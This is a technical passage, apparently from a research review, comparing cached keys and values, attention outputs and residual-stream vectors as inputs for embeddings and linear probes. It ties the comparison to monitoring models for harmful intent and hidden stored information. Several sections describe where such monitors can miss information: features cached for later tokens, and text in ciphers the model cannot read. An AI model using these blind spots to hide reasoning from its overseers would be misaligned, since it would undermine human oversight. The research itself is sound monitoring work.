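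The weighted variant averages over tokens using the last token's attention weights instead of equal weights. In LLaMA-2, this gives exactly the head outputs $z_n$ at the last token. It does badly on its own, presumably because the last token attends to whatever helps predict the next one. Much of this can be fixed with a prompt to sum up the sentence in one word, as in the earlier PromptEOL, or to forecast what follows in one word, as in Zhang and colleagues' FutureEOL. A further version, which they call aligned, multiplies the result by the output matrix $W_O$, so it reads the layer's attention output $a_n$.

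The main comparison covers 14 MTEB tasks in clustering, retrieval, sentence similarity, classification and reranking. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Vector | Prompt | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token, last layer | none | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Hidden states, all tokens, chosen layers | none | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Hidden states, weighted over tokens, last layer | none | 40.5 | 28.0 |
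| Hidden states, MetaEOL | eight prompts | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Values, all tokens, chosen layers | none | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Values, weighted by attention | none | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Values, weighted by attention | FutureEOL | 54.7 | 45.7 |
| Attention output (aligned) | FutureEOL | 55.0 | 56.8 |

Plain values come close to MetaEOL or beat it with about an eighth of the compute, because MetaEOL runs the model on each text eight times with different prompts. The output matrix makes almost no difference in LLaMA-2 but adds 11 points in Qwen-3. One likely reason is that, under grouped-query attention, the unaligned version averages the attention weights of the query heads that share a value head, while the real attention output keeps each head's own weights. The model also doesn't cache the vector that scores best. Zhang and colleagues report no result for hidden states averaged over the same layers under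 the same FutureEOL prompt, so the last two rows don't isolate the effect of the site.

### Why the hidden states scored so badly

The second and fifth rows of the table both average over all tokens and the same layers. Zhang and colleagues chose those layers because values did well there, which could have put hidden states at a disadvantage, but other choices did not help. Hidden states scored 32.4 when averaged over the upper half of LLaMA-2 and 31.3 over all its layers. The 19-point gap is therefore a real difference between the two vectors when they are measured with cosine similarity and simple classifiers.

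Apart from the projection, the two vectors still differ in that values come from normalised hidden states, while the baseline averaged raw ones. Raw averages are a poor choice in the middle layers of these models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied massive activations, enormous numbers in a few entries of a few tokens' residual vectors. These occur most regularly in the first token of a text. In LLaMA-2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, and in Qwen-3 8B 99.93% did. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such a token's activations are hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens. According to Sun and colleagues, massive activations appear in the second layer of LLaMA-2 and disappear in the 31st of 32. In Qwen-3 they last from the 7th layer to the final two of 36. All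 the layers that Zhang and colleagues chose fall within those ranges.

An invented example shows what this can do to a search. Suppose that a text's first token has the number 2,000 in one entry, where other tokens have nearly nothing, and that the rest of the averaged vector always has length 10. In a claim of 20 tokens, the outlier contributes 2,000/20 = 100 to the average. In an abstract of 400 tokens with exactly the same content it contributes 5, and in an unrelated abstract of 200 tokens it contributes 10. Their cosines with the claim are

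$$\frac{100 \cdot 5 + 10 \cdot 10}{\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2}\,\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.53, \qquad \frac{100 \cdot 10 + 0}{\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2}\,\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.70$$

and the unrelated abstract wins because it is shorter. Normalising each token's vector before averaging brings the first token down to roughly the same length as the others, and then it counts as one token among many.

The scores on single tasks fit this account fairly well.

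| Task | LLaMA-2, hidden states | LLaMA-2, values | Qwen-3, hidden states | Qwen-3, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (retrieval) | 0.3 | 54.6 | 0.7 | 58.9 |
| ArguAna (retrieval) | 47.5 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 43.1 |
| STSBenchmark (similarity) | 12.3 | 63.0 | 28.1 | 63.2 |
| Banking77 (classification) | 66.5 | 76.2 | 61.6 | 76.5 |
| EmotionClassification | 38.9 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 35.7 |

Hidden states failed almost completely on SciFact, which matches short scientific claims to much longer abstracts, but did about as well as values on ArguAna, which matches arguments to other arguments of similar length. If hidden states simply lacked the meaning of a text, they should have done poorly on both retrieval tasks.

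Averaged hidden states can score far higher on SciFact than these baselines. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) put an instruction before the text and took a plain average over tokens, which scored 42.1 with Mistral-7B, 49.1 with Gemma2-9B and 27.2 with Qwen2-1.5B. Their models and prompts differ from Zhang and colleagues', so the scores are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to treat a score below 1 as typical of hidden states. In the same experiments, reading only the last token cut Mistral-7B's score from 42.1 to 0.35. Changing only which tokens are read can therefore produce a gap as wide as those researchers attribute to the choice of vector.

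Researchers had seen a similar problem in older models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five entries often dominated the cosine similarity between hidden states but did not dominate the models' behaviour. After a correction for those entries, the quality of word representations remained good at every layer, including later layers where it had seemed poor.

Outliers can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also averaged LLaMA-2's keys, which start from the same normalised vectors as its values, and these scored only 37.1 on average and 0.9 on SciFact. Queries also averaged 37.1, the MLP's inner activations 45.5, and values from the same upper half of the network 50.9. The value matrix therefore seems to bring out meaning in a way that the key matrix does not. Describing this as a finding about "the cache" is too broad, because it supports values but gives almost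 no support to keys. Still, all four kinds of vector beat the raw hidden states, which again suggests a weak baseline. Averaging the normalised hidden states over the same layers and tokens would separate the effect of the value matrix from that of the weak baseline, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The advantage of values is smaller and less consistent when the reader has its own weights to train. Most of the 14 tasks compare embeddings directly, but for Banking77 and EmotionClassification the benchmark fits a logistic regression to them, which amounts to a linear probe. Values still scored 10 to 15 points higher than hidden states on Banking77, where the labels are the purposes of bank customers' questions, but only about one point higher on EmotionClassification, where the labels are emotions. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on about a million examples,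 once to produce good averaged values and once to produce good averaged last-layer hidden states. Values then scored higher in LLaMA-2 (62.1 to 61.3), and hidden states scored higher in Qwen-3 (61.4 to 60.8). Fine-tuning changes the model as well as the reader, so this is not a probing result, but it gives little reason to think that hidden states are inherently worse at representing meaning.

### Reusing the cache to judge reasoning

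Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, argue for using the cache because it is already in memory, so reusing it adds little overhead. They therefore ask only whether the cache is good enough, and test it on two tasks.

In the first, a score computed from internal vectors has to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. An existing method, Chain-of-Embedding, averages the hidden states over all tokens at each layer and treats the averages as a path through the network. It measures the length of each step along the path and the angle by which the direction of the vector changes, and it combines these into a score. Xing and colleagues turned the method on its side. They average the values over all layers at each token $t$, so the path runs from token to token:

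$$e_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad \Delta r_t = \lVert e_{t+1} - e_t \rVert, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = \arccos\frac{e_{t+1} \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert\,\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

One version of the score averages a weighted sum of $\Delta r_t$ and $\Delta\theta_t$, and the other treats each pair as a complex number. The table shows the higher AUROC of the two on answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, and TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems.

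| Model and test | Hidden states, path over layers | Cache, path over layers | Cache, path over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TheoremQA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-7B, MATH | 0.77 | not reported | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-7B, TheoremQA | 0.67 | not reported | 0.89 |

The last column beats the first in three of four rows, and Xing and colleagues call the cache competitive or superior. But those columns differ in the direction of the path as well as in the vector. When both paths run over layers, the hidden states do better. Nobody tested hidden states with a path over tokens, which could well match the cache. The hidden-state figures also come from the original Chain-of-Embedding paper, which used Llama-3-8B instead of 3.1, so for that model the two methods were applied to different answers.

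The baseline gives another reason to doubt the Qwen2 result for TheoremQA. Xing and colleagues scored the same answers by the model's token probabilities and got an AUROC of 0.05. That is far worse than guessing, but reversing the sign of the score would give 0.95, which is higher than the cache achieved. Some simple property of the text, such as repetition in the failed answers, may separate right answers from wrong ones in this set without any information about the reasoning.

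The second job is to decide how long a model should reason. Some models can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first, which is wasted on easy questions. Xing and colleagues average keys and values from selected layers and recent tokens, then use a small two-layer network to turn the average into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. They trained the network on 7,500 questions, each labeled 0 or 25 if the model's direct answer was right, depending on the answer's length, 75 if only the reasoned answer was right, and 100 if both were wrong. When the score is high, the program inserts the marker that starts a chain of reasoning. One version decides once, before the answer begins. The other keeps checking and can turn reasoning on or off mid-answer.

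The figure of 5.7 times fewer tokens comes from the second version with Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

| Qwen3-8B on MATH500 | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 56.8% | 616 |
| Switch during the answer | 57.8% | 727 |
| Decide once at the start | 60.4% | 3,963 |
| Always reason | 61.0% | 4,150 |

The saving is large compared with constant reasoning, but nearly all of it comes from answering directly, and the cache adds one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. Choosing at random which questions get a chain of reasoning would be expected to score 56.9% with the same number of tokens as the mid-answer switch, and 60.8% with as many as the one-time decision, slightly more than the cache-based choice. The result was better for DeepSeek-R1-14B, where the mid-answer switch scored 56.6% against about 54.1% for random choice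 at the same length. Xing and colleagues reported each method at the best of three settings, judged on these same test sets, which slightly inflates all the cache results. They did not run the switch on hidden states.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the cache is limited as a general-purpose embedding. On four classification tasks, they averaged Llama-3.1-8B's keys and values over tokens, heads and layers, which leaves only 256 numbers per text, and compared the result with Google's dedicated embedding model, gemini-embedding-001. The cache scored 59% on sorting DBpedia articles by subject, compared with 95% for Google's model, and 37% on classifying tweets by topic, compared with 71%. On a set of Amazon reviews, the cache scored 35%, while random vectors scored 52%. The researchers attribute the weak results partly to the small size of the heads, and they advise against using the cache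 for broad search.

An appendix compares the cache with hidden states on these four tasks, and the two sets of accuracies agree to four decimal places on every task. Different vectors would almost never match this closely, so both sets probably come from the same features, and they can't show that the cache and hidden states work equally well.

### Similar meaning and hidden knowledge

Even if values clearly scored best on these benchmarks, that would be little evidence that truth or intent is easier to read from them, because the tasks reward other things. Sentence similarity tests reward giving similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should get similar vectors because both are about the tower's location, but a truth probe has to separate them. In SciFact, an abstract counts as a correct result whether it supports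 the claim or refutes it. In ArguAna, the correct result is the best counterargument, which takes the opposite side. An embedding can do very well on both tasks by capturing the subject and ignoring which side is right.

The appeal to truth-conditional semantics does not close this gap. Zhang and colleagues use the sentence "The lab key is in my pocket" to explain that truth conditions specify the possible situations in which a sentence holds. But a probe for latent knowledge is meant to recover the key's actual location, and someone can understand the sentence perfectly in this sense without knowing where the key is.

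Cosines are also a poor guide to what a trained probe can find. If a single direction marks statements as true or false and accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, reversing it changes the cosine between two otherwise identical vectors from 1 to 0.98. This would barely affect embedding tests, but a linear probe could still separate the two cases perfectly if nothing else varied along that direction. A vector can also be excellent for search even though the projection that produced it removed the direction for truth.

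One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that hidden states are better than values for detecting a model's intent. When they trained classifiers to predict the next token, hidden states outperformed averaged values by 15 to 20 percentage points. The pressure to predict the next token makes the last hidden state a poor summary of the text but a good source for what the model will write next, which a monitor often needs to know.

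## The view that the cache is the model's memory across tokens

The last hidden state is useful for predicting what a model will write next, but it may reveal little about information the model computed earlier and will use only later, because that information can stay at the earlier token's position until an attention head reads it. On this view, the state of a generating model is its whole cache, and the newest token's residual vector only summarises the current step.

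Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, put the view formally. Write $M_t$ for the cache after token $t$, $\tau_t$ for the token itself, $o_t$ for the last layer's residual vector and $U$ for the unembedding matrix:

$$M_t = \big\{(k_{1:t}^{(\ell)}, v_{1:t}^{(\ell)})\big\}_{\ell=1}^{L}, \qquad (M_t, o_t) = f(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad p(\tau_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(o_t U)$$

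At each step, the model takes the cache $M$ and one new token and produces a longer cache and an output $o_t$. The program discards $o_t$ after using it to choose the next token, so an earlier step can affect a later one only through $M$ or the tokens.

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, had already compared transformers with recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries one state vector of fixed size from token to token. A transformer's state gains an entry with every token. To see how much of this state a model needs, they let the cache grow to a set size, then deleted the least-attended entry at each step. On whole books, models with an eighth of the usual 4,096 entries predicted text almost as well as with all of them. Answering questions about research papers required half the entries. Such questions often depend on one detail, which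 may have been deleted because it received little attention at earlier steps.

Oomerjee and colleagues also prove that the cache and $o_t$ together form the "terminal bottleneck" between the text so far and the text to come, meaning the last point through which all of the earlier text's influence on the later text passes. This is better read as a result about the model's wiring than about information, because the cache is special only in that the next step's attention heads read it directly. If $o_t$ alone almost surely identifies the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, then $o_t$ is an even later bottleneck in Shannon's terms. The text is also a complete state, since it determines the cache, and Oren and colleagues note that their argument holds equally for models run without a cache.

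### Up through the layers, sideways through the cache

The writer Janus informally describes the same structure as two information highways. The residual stream carries information up through the layers at each position, and keys and values carry it from each position to later ones. For example, in a model with two layers and three tokens, let $h_i^{(1)}$ be the vector that enters layer 1 at position $i$ (the token's embedding), $h_i^{(2)}$ the vector between the layers, and $h_i^{(3)}$ the vector that leaves layer 2. Layer 1 computes its keys and values from $h_i^{(1)}$, and layer 2 from $h_i^{(2)}$.

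Information about token 1 can reach $h_3^{(3)}$, which predicts the fourth token, in three ways:

- Layer 1 processes it at position 1, and a layer-2 head at position 3 reads the result from $v_1^{(2)}$.
- A layer-1 head at position 2 reads $v_1^{(1)}$, and a layer-2 head at position 3 reads the result from $v_2^{(2)}$.
- A layer-1 head at position 3 reads $v_1^{(1)}$, and the residual stream at position 3 carries the result up.

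The number of routes between tokens grows rapidly with model size. In a 32-layer model, about $10^{30}$ routes connect two tokens a hundred positions apart, so copies of a useful fact may well exist in several places.

A result computed at one position need not reach a later one. Suppose that token 1 is a number and that layer 1's MLP computes whether it is prime, which the embedding does not already show. The answer enters $h_1^{(2)}$, and from there $v_1^{(2)}$. Only a layer-2 head that attends to position 1 can fetch it, because the other two routes out of position 1 carry only $v_1^{(1)}$, a projection of token 1's embedding. If no layer-2 head at position 3 attends to position 1, the answer does not reach position 3, but it stays in the cache, where token 4 or token 400 can still fetch it.

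| What a linear probe reads | Does it find the answer? |
|---|---|
| Residual vector at token 3, between the layers | no |
| Layer-2 key and value of token 3 | no |
| Residual vector at token 3, after layer 2 | only if a layer-2 head fetched it |
| Layer-1 key and value of token 1 | no, layer 1 has not computed it yet |
| Layer-2 key and value of token 1 | yes, if the projections keep it |
| Residual vector at token 1, between the layers | yes |
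| Average residual vector over all three tokens, between the layers | yes, at a third of its strength |

A probe powerful enough to test for primes itself could do better wherever a copy of the number is present. The failures in this table come from reading the wrong token or the wrong depth, and reading a key or value at token 3 does not help.

Layer 2's update at position 1, however, goes into $h_1^{(3)}$, which no layer projects into a key or value, so the update never enters the cache. It can influence position 2 only by changing which token the model picks. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out how little information the token can carry. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the cache entry for one token in Llama-3.1-8B can hold about a million bits.

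Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) observed in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that the same restriction applies at every depth. Layer 20 at a later token can read what layers 1 to 19 computed at an earlier token, but nothing from higher layers. This can cause errors on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, if the model identifies the country too late for the remaining layers to find the capital. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures.

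They tested the missing route with a puzzle that required tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. A standard two-layer transformer handled up to 6 shuffles and performed at chance from 12 on, even with eight times the training steps of their basic version. A model of the same depth that passed its output distribution to the next position, and was trained one position after another, solved every length up to 16, the longest in training. In such a model, the last layer's work reaches later tokens without passing through an emitted token, so the account above no longer holds.

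In standard transformers, the restriction also limits how far unwritten reasoning can go. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Hidden paths can go only up through the layers or right to later tokens, so the chain's length depends mainly on the number of layers. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ operations on a text of $T$ tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20. A model can store many results in its cache, but it has to write some of them down to build a longer chain of steps.

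Many shallow results could still matter for monitoring. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) raises the case where a single step writes thousands of bits to the cache and the next several thousand steps simply read them. A probe on the newest token would detect each bit only around the time it is used.

One experiment shows a trained model reading something from its cache that the text does not contain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers added a vector for a concept, such as cats, to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it built the cache for a first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a thought. They had fixed the wording of the first exchange beforehand, so only the cache could carry the difference. When the prompt included an explanation of how such information could travel, drawn partly from Janus's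 post, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, according to the accompanying post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*. Without the explanation, the probability rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The injected concept was artificial, and rebuilding the cache from the text would have erased it. In ordinary generation, the text determines the cache, so the cache contains no hidden information of this kind, only results that a reader of the text would have to recompute. Experiments with cache transplants and filler tokens can test whether models rely on these results in their reasoning.

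### Why training would store a fact before it is needed

A language model's training scores it on the next token at each position, so it may seem odd that it would compute anything at token 1 that helps only at token 400. The gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, explains how this can happen. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split it into two parts. With $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$,

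$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i}\Big[\;\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{state}}\;\Big]$$

The prediction term and the state term both shape the hidden state at position $i$. The prediction term improves the prediction made at that position. The state term comes from errors at later positions, passed back through attention, so it favors keys and values that are useful later.

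*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why hidden states contain information about the future. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes features at one token that don't help with the next prediction but do help at later tokens. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help with the next prediction also happen to help later, and the model does no extra computation for later tokens. The difference matters for probing because a breadcrumb should show up wherever the model is predicting the next token, while a pre-cached feature may have no visible effect until the model uses it at a later token.

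They began with a task that a small model can solve well only by pre-caching. Each position $n$ receives a random number $r_n$ and a biased coin flip $z_n$, which equals 1 with probability $p$. The target is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, r_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, r_n$$

The value $\sin(10r_n)$ is useless at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. An efficient two-layer model computes it at position $n$ in layer 1 and collects the ten most recent sines in layer 2. A linear probe cannot compute the sine from the number because $r$ and $\sin(10r)$ are almost uncorrelated. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the input holds almost no usable information about the sine for such a probe.

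The small trained models followed this scheme. After layer 1, linear probes at position $n$ found $\sin(10\,r_n)$ but none of the earlier sines, which appeared there only after layer 2. As in the two-layer example above, a probe on the newest token between the layers misses all ten stored values. Even after layer 2, the ten values lie along a single direction, because the model keeps their sum. A linear probe given only this sum can recover it, but explains just a tenth of the variance in any one value.

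The models stored the sines even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of them are never used. To check that the state term was responsible, Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which blocks the gradient from each position's loss to earlier positions. Ordinary models had errors below 0.1, while myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

The result was much weaker on real text. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was trained from scratch in both ways, along with a third version that had no access to earlier tokens.

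| GPT-2 training | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model thus got about 94% of the benefit of context from features that training had shaped only for predicting the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis, although the texts were only 64 tokens long, so the model had few later tokens to prepare for. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from ordinarily trained checkpoints, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features. All of these models are small by current standards, so the trend with size is more relevant now than the 94% figure from GPT-2.

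More recent work suggests that predicting the next token and storing information for later tokens interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues inserted an extra "predict" token after every input token, had the model make all its predictions there, and discarded the extra token's keys and values after 64 tokens, so only the input tokens' entries stayed in the cache permanently. These models had lower loss than standard ones at every size from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the gap grew from 0.042 to 0.068. A control that had the same extra computation and long-term cache size, but did not separate predicting from storing, did worse than the separated design at every size. When the researchers deleted all long-term entries older than 64 tokens, the separated models' performance fell 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's. Standard hidden states therefore look like a compromise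 between predicting and storing, though the experiment does not measure how much a standard model stores.

### Features that seem useless

The most detailed evidence about particular features comes from *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), which examines why models represent things that do not help predict the next token. It adds a third explanation, *circuit sharing*, to the earlier two. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also tends to appear at others where it serves no purpose. The researchers repeated a model's training exactly, split each update into direct, pre-cached and shared parts, and estimated how much each part had contributed to a given feature.

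They tried this on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could partly recover even squares that have no bearing on which moves are legal next. The direct part contributed nothing measurable to these squares, the pre-cached part contributed a little, and the shared part apparently contributed more. An unneeded feature in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the model is saving it for later, since the feature may be a by-product of shared weights.

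On children's stories, four-layer language models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap in GPT-2, a far larger model. The data and the length of training also differ, so the losses are not directly comparable, but size is clearly not the only thing that determines how much a model pre-caches. Probes for parts of speech and other grammar did about equally well on both kinds of model. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, which in the middle layers came more from pre-caching than from direct learning.

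Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a residual vector into many separate components of which few are active at once. They deleted one feature at one token $i$, and measured with the KL divergence how much each later prediction changed. With $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of token $j$, their score is

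$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If deleting a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later ones by 0.5 in total, $Q$ is 5. Scores ranged from 0.002 to nearly 14,000, and the highest belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code. Features related to code, maths, syntax and text structure were over-represented at both extremes. This makes sense for code, where an opening line can determine what is allowed much further down.

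Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-$Q$ features let a probe predict tokens in advance. For distances of up to five tokens ahead, they trained a linear map from the residual vector to the future token and checked which features the map relied on. This reliance correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, meaning that features with delayed effects contributed less to look-ahead than features with immediate ones. They take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

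Pre-cached features may still be common and important despite this result. The look-ahead map passes through the model's unembedding matrix, so it favours features that point toward particular words. A feature such as "inside a class definition" affects later words only after further computation, so it would contribute little to a linear map's predictions. The negative correlation matters for monitoring because a probe that predicts the model's next few words well may be missing exactly those features whose effects come later.

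### Earlier positions in the residual stream

The case that models store information at earlier tokens for later use is good, at least in small models and on formal text. This supports probing more positions, but it doesn't favor keys and values over residual vectors. Since keys and values are projections of the residual vectors entering each layer, a researcher could define $M_t$ as those vectors at every past position. Wu and colleagues do almost this when they write each step as a function of earlier hidden states, and they note that it is a choice. Their probes and those of Rofin and colleagues also read residual vectors, and both groups found the stored features by looking at the right layer and position. In the two-layer example, a probe could read the answer from either the layer-2 value of token 1 or the residual vector it was computed from.

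A monitor can cover earlier positions without going back to them if it applies a probe to each token's residual vector as the model produces it and saves the scores. Those scores stay valid because later tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. The saved scores are not enough when a developer thinks of a new question partway through, or when the answer depends on two tokens together, such as a name at token 1 and an account number at token 300 that the model has not yet connected. Both cases require stored vectors, and an ordinary inference program keeps the keys and values in memory but not the residual vectors.

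If each hidden state mixes information for the next prediction with information for later tokens, the value matrix may also filter out some of the information used only for the next prediction. That would add to the advantage of value probes when labels are scarce, but none of these studies measured it. A probe that reads residual vectors at past positions after the last layer can pick up information added by that layer, which was available to later tokens only through the one word the model wrote.

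## Do probes on attention heads beat probes on the residual stream?

Probes on attention head outputs score a few points higher than probes on the residual stream in some studies and lower in others. These studies cover several tasks, including detecting harmful requests and predicting false answers. All but one of them probed attention outputs rather than the keys and values in the cache. The exception used a robot-control model and gave no separate figures for keys and values.

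### Attention outputs as evidence about the cache

An attention output mixes the values of many tokens. If a probe on that output beats a probe on the current token's residual vector, the mixing may be the reason, so a probe on cached values would not necessarily beat the residual probe too.

Because the layer adds its attention output to the residual stream, the output equals the difference between the residual vectors after the addition ($h_i'$) and before it ($h_i$):

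$$a_i = h_i' - h_i, \qquad w \cdot a_i = w \cdot h_i' - w \cdot h_i$$

For every linear probe on a layer's attention output, a linear probe on these two residual vectors therefore gives the same score. (Gemma 2 normalises the attention output before adding it, and there the identity holds for the normalised vector.)

A probe on the attention output can beat a probe on a single residual vector, even though the residual stream contains the same information. Suppose that, along some direction, attention adds 1 when a request is harmful and 0 when it is not, and that the amount already present varies between texts with a standard deviation of 5. A probe on the attention output separates the two cases perfectly, but a probe along the same direction in $h_i'$ has an AUROC of only 0.56, because the existing variation is much larger than the difference attention adds. A probe on both $h_i$ and $h_i'$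 also separates the cases perfectly.

### Harmful requests

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared probe sites in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, keeping most other things equal. They built a monitor that checks, token by token, whether a user is getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the residual stream, the attention outputs or the MLP outputs from all layers at once. To prevent one alarming word from deciding the outcome, they averaged the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens and trained it on the mean of the eight highest windows. The three kinds of vector have the same length, so in Llama-3.1-8B every probe reads 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token.

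Their main metric, log-space AUROC, measures how many harmful exchanges a probe catches at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, because a monitor for mostly harmless traffic must keep false alarms rare. It is much stricter than ordinary AUROC. On the chemistry tests, their probe for Llama had an ordinary AUROC of 98.7% and a log-space AUROC of about 82%.

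On the biology tests, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in Gemma-2-9B. On the chemistry tests, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points, respectively. The study's figure of 7 to 12% comes from the chemistry tests and mainly reflects MLP outputs. In one of the three models, attention outputs trailed MLP outputs on chemistry by 9.8 points, so their lead over the residual stream was at most 2.2 points.

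He et al. conclude that the residual stream consistently underperforms, but in their results it beats MLP outputs on Llama's biology tests. Attention outputs lead MLP outputs there by up to 3.5 points and lead the residual stream by only 1.5.

The 1.5-point lead for attention in Llama could be noise. On the chemistry tests, the same method's scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points with Llama, 0.3 with Qwen and 0.9 with Gemma. The MLP's 12-point lead in chemistry is much larger than any of these. The researchers picked the site for each domain by its performance, but choosing among three sites can't produce a gap that large.

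The gap still doesn't show that the residual stream lacks the information. Subtracting one layer's residual vector from the next gives the sum of what attention and the MLP added, so a linear probe on the vectors between layers can't weight the two separately. If the MLP adds the signal and attention adds irrelevant variation, a probe on the MLP's output alone has an advantage. Residual vectors can also contain massive activations, and unless the researcher rescales the entries first, a probe trained with a single learning rate may make poor use of the small ones. The chemistry probes were also trained on synthetic requests and evaluated on attacks written by human testers, so the gap may partly reflect which features generalise to unfamiliar text.

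The same study gives good evidence that such probes respond to what the model understands. On text in five different character ciphers that Llama could not read, the probes' AUROC was around 60%. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to read the ciphers, a probe trained on the original model scored as high as 98.85% without retraining. A probe that relied only on the visible characters could not have improved.

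### Relations between entities

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for vectors that reveal which relation a model is about to complete, such as parent and child. They gave the model a sentence with two names blanked out and asked it to fill them in. The probe read the model's vectors just before the model wrote the second name. It learned from five examples of each relation, then classified new sentences. There were five relations, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

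They kept the heads apart by multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the output matrix:

$$\Delta_i^{h} = z_i^{h}\, W_O^{h}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{h} \Delta_i^{h}$$

Each $\Delta_i^h$ is what one head adds to the residual stream. The table compares probes on each $\Delta_i^h$ with probes on the full state at the same point in the layer, where the heads' contributions are added together. It shows accuracy in percent on the FewRel data set.

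| What the probe reads | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads separate, all earlier tokens | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| Full attention state | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| Heads separate, first name only | 65.0 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Heads summed, first name only | 59.6 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 |

Keeping the heads separate adds 4 to 7 points in the Llama models and nearly 15 in Qwen. Popovič and Färber list no separate result for the residual stream, so this is evidence that separate heads beat combined ones, but only indirect evidence that heads beat the residual stream.

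Part of the gain comes from how they limited the probe's size. For each relation, they kept the 3,000 most informative entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separate heads offer 4.2 million entries to choose from, 32 times as many as the combined vectors. They selected entries using only the training examples, so the selection did not inflate the test scores. However, the heads' separate contributions contain far fewer than 4.2 million independent numbers. In the three Llama models, the output matrix is square, so if it is invertible, $a_i W_O^{-1}$ recovers every head's output. A linear probe on all of $a_i$ could therefore weight each head's output independently, but a probe restricted to a few thousand entries generally can't, because every entry of $a_i$ mixes all the heads.

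In Qwen3-4B, the heads together produce 4,096 numbers per layer and the output matrix reduces them to 2,560, so adding the heads' contributions discards information. That may be one reason the gap is widest there, though Qwen also differs from the Llama models in other ways.

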